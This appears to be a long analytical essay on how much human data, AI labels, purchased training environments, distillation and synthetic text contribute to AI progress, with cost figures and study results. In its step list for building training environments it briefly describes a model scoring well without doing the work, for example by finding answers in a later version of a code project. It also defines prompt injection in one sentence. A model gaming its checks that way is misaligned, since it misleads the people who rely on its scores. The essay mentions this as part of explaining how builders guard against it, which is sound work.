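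Human checking had more effect when models could imitate it. Showing the AI judges similar pairs that people had already labelled improved the reward model by 0.9 points over unguided AI labels. The researchers then had the guided judges and reward models sort the remaining millions of pairs with no further human work, which produced the largest gains of the project. In an earlier version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set had brought no improvement. The number of human labels is therefore a poor measure of their contribution, since a few can determine how models label many more pairs.

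### Where AI judges fail

Some answers are harder for a model to judge than others. On the JudgeBench benchmark, a model must pick the correct one of two answers to a difficult question. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o did so 75.0% of the time in mathematics but only 50.6% of the time on knowledge questions, which is no better than chance. The reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort, scored 100% on coding and 67.5% on knowledge. Newer models will do better, but the reason for the gap will probably remain, which is that a judge can work through a programming problem step by step but can't use reasoning to supply an obscure fact it never learned.

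Judging harm is different because the right label depends on a written policy. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave people and models the same detailed definitions of harmful content. In all three categories tested, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 agreed unanimously more often than three human annotators did. People tended to react to alarming words instead of following the definitions, for example by flagging a death threat with no identifiable target, and they also confused neighbouring categories. Developers revise these policies often, and human annotators need retraining after a revision, while a model can read the latest version each time.

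The three models learned from much of the same web, so they could share a misunderstanding and agree on the wrong label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a biased or overconfident judge can distort the goal a model learns. Collecting more labels from the same judge would not correct this bias. The review describes methods that combine many AI labels with a small number of careful human ones, using the human labels to reveal and offset the judge's bias.

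These studies can't settle how much the leading models owe to human labels, because, as Lambert notes, the mix behind those models is unknown.

### Votes from users

Users have an advantage over both contractors and AI judges, since they know what they wanted when they asked. They also have no reason to choose carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careful ones by showing users answers from two models of different quality. They assume that

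P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2),

where p is how often a fully attentive user would pick it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If attentive users pick the stronger model 70% of the time, someone with η = 0.5 picks it 60% of the time and someone who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. A company can estimate η from a user's past choices and train only on votes from attentive users.

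The main version of the method assumes that attentive users all favour the stronger model equally often. Someone who carefully chooses the weaker model for its shorter answers would look careless, and the filter would remove a real preference. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their questions into account when this assumption fails.

Votes can also be used to test models. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, compare two answers, and their votes determine a ranking of models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies systematic problems with that ranking and suggests that some arose gradually from design choices and concessions to certain large providers. A developer with access to the votes could train a model on them to give answers that Arena's visitors like. The model would then rise in the ranking, and the rise would measure how much the votes helped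 it on the voters' own test. As with InstructGPT, the rise would be little evidence of ability on tasks the voters never set.

### How reliable the labels are

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people have preferences to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels record an opinion the person made up on the spot, or no opinion at all. One rater in their data gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to three identical exchanges in which a user typed "Hello" and the model offered help. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request worded differently.

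These are extreme cases. When raters scored pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, 71% of the scores differed by 15 points or less and 17% differed by more than 30. The researchers had only three such pairs, so the percentages may not hold for other content.

They found that removing the less consistent half of the raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. They measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the labels stricter.

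The 18.6% figure comes from one dataset and from simulated panels of five raters, in which small changes can easily tip a majority. It does not mean that 18.6% of harm labels are wrong. Panels drawn only from the consistent half of raters reversed 17 verdicts, and panels drawn only from the inconsistent half reversed 11, so part of the effect probably comes from any change in who is on the panel. A rater who sees real differences between two prompts about self-harm would also count as inconsistent by this measure. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

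Other faults in the labels are easier to predict. Lambert lists labelers' tendency to reward long answers, flattery and a good opening, which a model can learn from the labels. Adding more labelers with the same biases would reinforce those biases, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate.

### Adding ability or bringing it out

Preference training could give a model a new ability or make it more likely to use one it already has. One way to tell which is to test how much a better prompt improves a model without this training. For InstructGPT, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would prompt GPT-3 to be helpful, and used the best they found. InstructGPT's win rate over GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when GPT-3 was given this prompt. The difference in their Bradley-Terry scores shrank from 1.73 to 0.90, so an hour or two of work on a prompt removed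 nearly half of InstructGPT's advantage.

The other half need not be new ability, since two people are unlikely to have found the best possible prompt in two hours. InstructGPT also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a supplied text (21% against 41%). The prompt contained all the facts it needed, so the improvement required better use of those facts rather than new knowledge. InstructGPT could also follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although at least 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English and very little involved code. A few thousand examples could hardly have taught it French, so it must have learned the language in pretraining.

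Standard tests support the same reading. After preference training alone, the largest model's score on DROP fell from 35.3 to 27.8, even with worked examples in the prompt. Mixing pretraining text into the training raised it to 33.3. The model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag only when its training included this extra text, so the labels probably didn't cause the improvement.

Lee and colleagues improved a model without any new human labels. They had the model score its own answers for helpfulness and trained it on those scores, and people preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time. The scoring model and the trained model started out the same, so the training could only draw on what the model already knew, including its ability to recognise better answers than it usually gave.

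The evidence therefore favours the view that ordinary ratings of which answer is better bring out abilities a model already has rather than add new ones. Labels from people who look up facts may be an exception, because they can contain information the model never had. The gains in *Skywork-Reward-V2* are consistent with this, but those scores measure how well a reward model picks between answers, not what a language model can do after training on the reward model's choices.

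## What developers pay for human data, and what the payments show

Developers increasingly pay people for specialist work that models cannot yet do well, rather than for quick ratings. Outsiders can count some of these payments and use them to estimate how much people contribute. Such estimates are tolerable for newly commissioned data but very poor for text that developers copied from the web.

### From crowd work to experts

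The data industry used to need huge numbers of people for short, simple tasks. Scale AI reached a valuation of nearly $14 billion by organising hundreds of thousands of workers, according to the article *Feeding the machine*. In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor, then a small recruitment startup, for 1,200 software engineers. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor describes a shift around that time from crowd workers, who often just picked the better of two answers, to teams of engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers who build tests and training environments.

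OpenAI's Project Mercury is an example of the newer work. El Chmouri (2025) reported in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* that more than 100 former investment bankers were writing prompts and building financial models for $150 an hour. The Decoder's summary of the story, *Bloomberg*, adds that outside firms recruit the bankers and that each builds one model a week. A finished financial model can be a demonstration for the AI to imitate or the reference answer for an automatically scored task.

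Developers also buy recordings of people at work. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's actions in an app. A recording of a complete piece of work can cost around 10,000 yuan.

### How people build a training environment

Take one of Epoch AI's examples, a task in which the model must turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region. Making it involves roughly these steps:

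1. **The setting and tools.** Engineers build a copy of a spreadsheet program, fill it with realistic data and decide what the model can do there, such as clicking buttons or running code. One copy can support hundreds of tasks.
2. **The task.** Someone who knows the work writes the instructions and a reference solution.
3. **The scoring.** A program compares the model's table with the reference. For work with no single right answer, another model may grade it against a list of criteria.
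4. **The difficulty check.** Existing models attempt the task many times. If every attempt gets the same score, the model has no successful strategy to learn from, so buyers often want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If there are none, a second person may try the task without seeing the solution, to make sure it is possible.
5. **The check against cheating.** The builders look for ways to score well without doing the work. In a programming task, for instance, the model might find the answer in a later version of the same project. They close the gap and test again, usually many times.

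Developers also need a continuing supply of harder tasks, because a task becomes less useful as the model gets better at it. One of Epoch AI's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, according to the same interviews, and $20,000 was possible but rare. By July 2026 the best software engineering tasks were selling for more than $10,000, according to *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's report on a discussion by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The setting for a task costs extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

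Companies rarely publish how long a task takes to make, but wages allow a rough estimate. Mechanize, which sells software engineering environments to AI labs, offers $500,000 a year in its job advertisement *Senior Software Engineer*, or about $10,000 a week. At that salary, the price of a $2,000 task would cover about a day of work and the price of a $20,000 task two weeks, before any other costs. Building the settings for tasks can take much longer. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says that the startup Deeptune, which Mercor has since bought, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

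People in the industry disagree about whether experts are hard to find. Peter McIntyre, head of the environment company Trajectory Labs, needs specialists in prompt injection, which is hiding instructions in a web page or document to hijack a model. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he said there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". One of Epoch AI's interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy but managing them was hard, because contractors may secretly have a chatbot do the work. Both could be right, because experts such as former bankers are far more common than people who are very good at attacking AI systems. McIntyre also warns that building environments too quickly produces "slop".

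There is some evidence that poor training environments make models worse. *Echoverse* (2026), a Microsoft study, trained a model with 9 billion parameters to use websites. Training on shallow copies of the sites lowered its accuracy on real ones from 80% to 75%, while training on more detailed copies of the same kinds of site raised it to 85%. In a separate test, repairing a single faulty environment raised the trained model's score from 16.2% to 38.5%. Careful checking can still miss faults. People had screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, but 虎嗅网 reports that a later review found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined.

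### What developers spend on data and on compute

Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop foundation models. Mercor pays around two-thirds of its revenue to the contractors who do the work, so they received roughly $400 million. By June, its revenue was running at $2 billion a year.

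Mercor's rival Handshake has AI training revenue of nearly $1 billion a year, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Surge AI had already passed $1 billion a year by mid-2025. Together, the revenues of Mercor, Handshake and Surge suggest a market of at least $4 billion a year. This sum is rough because the figures are from different dates and data firms buy from each other, so an order like Scale's to Mercor could be counted twice.

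SemiAnalysis expects laboratories to spend more than $10 billion on data in 2026, apparently as a combined total. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at about the same amount in the third quarter of that year alone. Anthropic's figure probably includes the cost of running models for customers, so it overstates spending on research and training.

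The gap was larger still for environments alone. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. If Anthropic's compute spending grew steadily at You's rate, it came to about $26 billion over that year. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion on environments, they would have cost about 4% as much as the compute.

OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Epoch AI's figures imply that compute made up about half of that. The rest had to cover salaries and purchased data.

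Developers also spend compute on generating or rewriting data. Transformer cites guesses that this takes around 20% of compute. Epoch AI cites a projection of $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. If the 20% guess applied to that, it would come to $3.8 billion. This money pays for chips rather than people, so counting it could make total spending on data look much larger without any increase in what humans supply.

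### What the price of purchased data can show

Growth accounting would give Anthropic's environments about one twenty-fifth of the weight of its compute, on the assumption that price matches marginal value.

Some evidence supports the assumption for purchased data. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese developers now train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it was worth the money, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. A company that does this will probably stop paying for data that adds nothing.

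But developers can't always buy as much good data as they want. The founder of one environment company told Epoch AI that the only limit on its revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. If buyers would take more at today's price, another good task is worth more to them than it costs, and the data's share of costs understates its value.

Exclusivity, by contrast, makes spending overstate how much human data contributes. An environment costs four or five times as much if the seller agrees not to sell it to anyone else, but the model learns the same thing from it either way. The extra money buys an advantage over competitors.

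Human data's share of spending also depends on which costs are counted. Mechanize estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of compute, based on some 320 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. The compute cost is lower if a developer's own computing is cheaper than that. At $2,400, a $200 task would account for 8% of the combined cost of task and compute, a $2,000 task for 45%, and a $20,000 task for 89%. Even the share for the cheapest task is much higher than a company-wide comparison would suggest.

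### Text that cost almost nothing

Cost shares don't measure the value of web text, because developers copy it without paying the people who wrote it, which gives it a weight of about zero. Yet more text would have been very valuable to GPT-3, which would have gained more from twice the text than from twice the parameters.

Bargaining power explains much of the difference in pay. A developer can leave out any one forum post with no noticeable effect, so its author has little to withhold. Forum authors as a group could withhold something essential, but they have no practical way to act together. A former banker, by contrast, can refuse to build a financial model for less than $150 an hour.

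Some owners of large collections are paid for their data. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year under a 2024 licence, but the money does not go to the people who wrote the posts. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) points out that such agreements leave most authors unpaid.

They propose a different measure, the replacement cost, which is what a developer would have to pay people to write an equally large collection from scratch. They assume that a writer types 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, which works out to about $2.14 per thousand words. At that rate, writing the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would cost around $24 billion.

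Kandpal and Raffel applied the method to 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, partly because DeepSeek's training was unusually cheap. For three of the ten companies they examined, one training set would have cost more than a year's revenue.

The wage and typing speed are deliberately low, and the result is very sensitive to them. The fifteenth edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing, which is nearly 400 times what the method gives for its 40 million words. On the other hand, the method gives an advertisement the same value as a physics lecture of the same length, even though nobody would pay to have the advertisement rewritten.

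In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The table compares the settlement's per-book price with other ways of pricing a 70,000-word book.

| Basis for the price | Price of the book |
|---|---|
| Copied from the open web | About $0 |
| Typed at the minimum wage, by Kandpal and Raffel's method | $150 |
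| Anthropic's settlement | About $3,000 |
| Written at *Britannica*'s cost per word | $56,000 |

The $3,000 is a poor measure of how much a model learns from a book. The judge had already ruled that Anthropic could train on the books without permission, because training was fair use, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic could have bought and scanned a printed copy of each book for far less, as it did with other books. At 70,000 words each, the 500,000 books would contain only about 0.3% as much text as Llama 3 trained on.

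Replacement cost can also greatly exceed what text is worth to a developer, because developers can sometimes substitute other inputs. Chinchilla trained on 1.1 trillion more tokens than GPT-3. Paying people to write them would cost about $1.8 billion by Kandpal and Raffel's method. But the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that a much larger model could have matched Chinchilla without those tokens, using nearly seven times the compute. Chinchilla's training probably cost a few million dollars, so the additional compute would have cost tens of millions at most. A developer would have paid for the compute rather than hire writers, even at the minimum wage.

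That substitution has a limit, because even an infinitely large model can learn only so much from a fixed collection of text. Beyond that limit, the price of chips would no longer cap the value of additional text.

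## Human data inside distillation and synthetic data

Developers can also have a model generate text instead of copying it from the web or paying people to write it. People may have contributed to this text at several earlier points, even though it looks free of human labour.

### Four routes for human data

Human data can enter a synthetic dataset through:

- **The teacher's own training.** The model that writes the data learned from human text, and usually from demonstrations and preference labels too.
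- **The seed documents.** Many developers give the teacher existing pages to rewrite or turn into exercises. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a system that turns pretraining documents into mathematics problems.
- **The prompts or problems.** Someone chooses the topics or writes the questions.
- **The judge or answer key.** Someone supplies the correct answers, or the standard for deciding which outputs to keep.

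A rephrased web corpus depends most visibly on seed documents. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) made one by having Mistral 7B, a small open model, rewrite pages from Common Crawl, some in the clear style of an encyclopaedia and others as questions and answers. Each synthetic document therefore derives from a web page.

Model-written textbooks have no such source page. Microsoft's first Phi model, from 2023, trained partly on Python textbooks that GPT-3.5 wrote for topics and audiences the researchers chose. Nearly all the content came from what GPT-3.5 had learned from people. Most of Phi's training text was non-synthetic code and forum answers selected by a filter. Kang and colleagues note that the makers of a later model, Phi-4, acknowledged that training on synthetic text may weaken a model's grounding in facts.

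DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, learned to reason at length without human demonstrations, through reinforcement learning in which a program scored each answer for correctness and format. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. People had also written many of the training problems and their answers.

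Andrew Zhao and colleagues describe their 2025 method, Absolute Zero, as self-play with "zero data". It works as follows:

1. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output.
2. The model tries to work out the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself, given the other parts.
3. Python checks the answer by running the code.
4. Training rewards correct answers, and also rewards the model for writing tasks that it solves only some of the time.

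Training started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter coding model raised its average score on mathematics and programming tests from 40.2 to 50.4, slightly above similar models trained on human-curated problems. But the model had already learned to program from an enormous amount of human-written code, so "zero data" describes only the last stage of its training.

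| Data | Teacher or starting model | Seed documents | Prompts or problems | Judge or answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased web pages | Mistral 7B, trained on human text | Web pages | Researchers' instructions | Simple filtering rules |
| Phi's textbooks | GPT-3.5, trained on human text and labels | None | Topics and audiences chosen by researchers | No answer key |
| R1-Zero's attempts | DeepSeek-V3-Base, trained on web pages and books | None | Largely human problems | Largely human answers and tests, applied by a program |
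| Absolute Zero's tasks | Qwen2.5-Coder, trained on human text and code | One trivial program | Written by the model, in formats people designed | Python |

The starting model can account for most of a gain from reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding correct answers, and its score on a mathematics test rose by 29.1 points. With random rewards, it still rose by 21.4 points. Random rewards did little for other model families, so the training was probably bringing out habits that Qwen had learned earlier. A large gain after training therefore doesn't mean the training supplied much new information, though R1-Zero might have depended more on its answer key.

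### Leaving out the teacher's compute

Studies of software progress usually count the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to train its teacher, so what the model learned from its teacher looks like better software.

Counting only the student model's training compute can greatly overstate the efficiency gain from distillation. DistilBERT nearly matched its teacher, BERT, and Epoch AI reports that training it took about 3% of the compute used for BERT, an apparent gain of about 33-fold. But DistilBERT required training BERT first, so the two models together took about 103% of BERT's compute, and the first student saved no compute. If ten such students shared one teacher, each would account for about 13% of BERT's compute, and the gain would be nearly eightfold.

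The 33-fold figure is still useful to a developer who already has BERT and wants a model that needs less compute, but it is misleading as a measure of how much less compute the field needs to create that capability from scratch. It also leaves out the human contribution, since BERT's predictions passed on what BERT had learned from people.

A student model can also do better by learning from a teacher than by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after training on solutions by R1, the successor to R1-Zero, but only 47.0% when trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. An estimate that counts only the student's compute would attribute the whole difference to software.

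### Alleged distillation of Claude

Outsiders may not know when a model has been distilled from a competitor's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) makes a second set of allegations.

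| Developer | February allegation | September allegation |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | No new total |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

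The alleged campaigns used all four routes. Claude wrote answers for other models to imitate, and Anthropic says Zhipu also had it write tasks and judge outputs. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi allegedly gave Claude conversations between their own models and users. If so, those users supplied seed documents and prompts, probably without knowing it.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the other models gained. If an exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, DeepSeek's total in the February allegation would be 1.5 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek-V3-Base trained on. MiniMax's would be 130 billion, about three times the text that *Rufus-Air* used for supervised fine-tuning. But Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it gives no figures.

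The evidence is also hard to check, because Anthropic attributes the campaigns mainly using account and network records that outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. In July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 while developing its Kimi K3 model. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed it. Some researchers pointed instead to K3's technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

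Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have set a world record by building K3 within 15 days of Fable's release. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* gives Xia's dates as 1 July for Fable and 15 July for K3. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. Five weeks is still very short for pretraining a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, but it could be enough to add some training examples at the end of training.

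China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the accusation, saying that the claims lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). Neither Xia nor the ministry addressed the account traffic that Anthropic had described in February. On 30 September, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

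If even some of these allegations are right, excluding the models known to be distilled doesn't remove the accounting error. Transformer suggests that smaller companies can increase their effective compute severalfold by training on a stronger model's outputs. Estimates of Chinese developers' efficiency could be too high by a similar factor, though nobody has published the records needed to correct them.

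### How far synthetic text stretches human text

Kang and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether synthetic text can replace web text. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, and measured how well each predicted human text from varied sources. The table compares the main mixtures with web text alone.

| Training text | Result for models with 1 billion parameters |
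|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No clear advantage |
| One-third rephrased pages, two-thirds web text | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster, with larger training budgets |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web text | Worse |

A finer search found that the best share for rephrased pages was usually about 30%. The best share for textbooks was lower, often under 5% for small models with little training. Synthetic text worked best as a supplement, and projections from the experiment suggest that larger models tolerate less of it.

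A stronger teacher did not always help. Pages rewritten by Llama 3 8B were more useful than those from the 3-billion-parameter version, but pages from the 70-billion-parameter version were no better and sometimes worse. The largest teacher should have helped most if the benefit came mainly from the teacher's extra knowledge, so the result fits better with the idea that rephrasing makes facts in the original pages easier to learn. Kang and colleagues tested this only on a small student trained on 5 billion tokens, so stronger teachers may matter more in other settings.

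The 5-to-10-fold gain probably overstates what frontier developers could achieve. The comparison used unfiltered web text, and a good filter might have delivered some of the same benefit without rewriting. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to generate the synthetic text. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for training on it. For a student with 1 billion parameters and a mixture in which Mistral 7B wrote a third of the text, generation adds nearly 80% to the training compute. This lowers the gain to about 3-to-6-fold, even before counting the compute for reading the original pages or training Mistral. The generation compute matters less if the student is much larger or if many models use the same text.

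Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 compares rewriting with repetition more directly. A model trained on ten passes over the original encyclopaedia text scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The score was 27.4% with ten passes over a single rewritten version, and 28.9% with one pass over each of ten rewritten versions. Varied wording helped the model learn more from the same source, but the facts still came from the original text.

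### Model collapse

Repeated training on synthetic text can also erase rare information. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 10,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. A new model trained only on those documents could not learn about it, and neither could any model trained only on that model's output.

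Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this kind of decline, called model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Each generation tended to predict the original text less well. When they kept 10% of the original text in every round, the decline was minor.

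Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that replacing all the old data is unrealistic. Developers normally keep it and add to it. In a simple statistical model, they compared the two policies. If e is the error after the first round, the error after n rounds is

- e × n when new synthetic data replaces the old data;
- at most e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) when the data accumulates.

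After ten rounds, the error is 10e if new data replaces the old, but at most about 1.55e if the data accumulates. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.65e, however many rounds are run. Small language models trained on children's stories showed a similar difference. But accumulation takes more compute each round because the training set keeps growing. In later experiments by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues, each model trained on only a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, and performance declined slowly instead of collapsing.

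Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues use the term when adding more data stops improving a model, and Kang and colleagues report that Dohmatob's team found this with as little as 1% synthetic data. Kang and colleagues saw no such problem with rephrased pages at the scales they tested, and the mixture with one-third encyclopaedia-style pages had the lowest projected loss limit. Their results for textbooks fitted the pessimistic prediction better, but the models trained on textbooks may have done badly simply because textbooks lack much of the language found in the test sources. The study covered only one generation of synthetic data.

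The danger is therefore greatest when unchecked model output replaces human text over several generations. Developers can largely avoid this by keeping their existing archives. The experiments show that existing human text is important, but they are weaker evidence about the need for new human text, because they tested models on a fixed body of text and not on facts discovered later.

### Information that does not come from people

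A model that rewrites a page can draw only on the page and what it already knows, so it can't reliably tell whether a new claim is true. An outside check can supply the missing information.

A proof checker determines whether every step of a proof follows from the axioms. People invented the axioms and may have written the theorem, but they need not have known whether the proof would work. Running a program also produces an output that nobody had worked out beforehand. The result of a game shows which player's moves won, and AlphaGo Zero used such results to improve without human games. Transformer describes a similar method in mathematics, in which a model generates many problems and developers keep only the examples whose answers pass a check.

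Automatic scoring can still rely on information from people. A program that compares an answer with a contest's published solution uses an answer key that a person wrote. Software tests can encode a programmer's view of what the code should do. AI judges depend on people too, since they learned from human writing.

A check can also provide very little new information. A pass-or-fail result carries one bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only about 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in 100 attempts. Human text helps because it gives the model enough skill to pass more often.

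## Why the contribution of data is hard to isolate

Estimates of how much AI progress came from data range from almost none to most of it. Missing records and conflicting definitions explain some of this spread. Part of it would remain even with perfect records, because how much a model improves with better text depends on its design, its size and the tests used to evaluate it.

### Gains that overlap

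Improvements often produce a smaller gain together than their separate results suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues replaced components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and worked out how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same loss. Multiplying the separate gains implies that a modern transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older network design, but a direct comparison gave 7.9 times. For four changes to the transformer since 2017, multiplying the separate gains gave 3.55, while the measured combined gain was 1.33.

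They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T, because the other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much modern engines matter. The size of the overlap is uncertain, though. When they used individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the 1.33 became 2.7, which is much closer to the product.

These experiments used a single text collection. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, also treated data as fixed when measuring a 3.5-fold gain from three improvements to a small version of GPT-2. Studies of filtering usually vary the data and keep the training recipe fixed. An experiment would have to vary both to show whether the gains from better text and better recipes overlap.

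In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined recipes and text collections from different years. They report a 12.0-fold gain from newer text and a 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes, which multiply to 44-fold. But changing both together raised efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The interval around the yearly rate gives a six-year range of 11-fold to 20-fold.

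Text's share of the 15-fold gain depends on whether the change in text is counted before or after the change in recipe. The shares in the table are calculated on a logarithmic scale, on the assumption that both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and the 2019 text.

| Order | Gain from text | Gain from recipes | Text's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text first | 12.0-fold | 1.25-fold | 92% |
| Recipes first | 4.0-fold | 3.7-fold | 52% |
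| Shapley value | 7.0-fold | 2.1-fold | 72% |

Patel and Han don't say which recipe they kept fixed when comparing text collections, or which text they kept fixed when comparing recipes. If both comparisons used the newest versions instead, the 92% and the 52% would swap and the Shapley value would stay the same.

Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, which seems to conflict with the gap between 44 and 15. Their evidence is that separate effects for text and recipe explain 88% of the variation in test scores. But that figure is about test scores rather than compute, and a model may need very little extra compute to gain a point in one part of the range and a great deal in another. The newest recipe with the newest text is also only one of 49 combinations, so its score could fall well short of the prediction without changing the 88% much. The joint gain is more direct evidence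 about compute, and it suggests that the gains from text and recipe overlap considerably.

### Gains that change with scale

Gundlach and colleagues also trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted each group's results to

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α,

where C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. With those exponents, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time compute grows tenfold. It was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the curves gives 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023.

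The last number is extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The largest experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 estimate is for 1.3 × 10²², about 65,000 times as many.

The latest version of the paper attributes 3,360-fold of the estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain to the algorithms it lists, down from 6,930-fold in an earlier version. This raises the remainder, which includes the contribution of data, from about 3-fold to 6.5-fold. When the researchers raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, the explained gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The remainder would then range from 45-fold to less than one, and a remainder below one would mean that the listed algorithms explain more than the whole gain.

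The estimate for a single component can also change the remainder a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues assume a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies, which found sevenfold and 20-fold gains respectively. With the sevenfold figure, the remainder shrinks to about 2.

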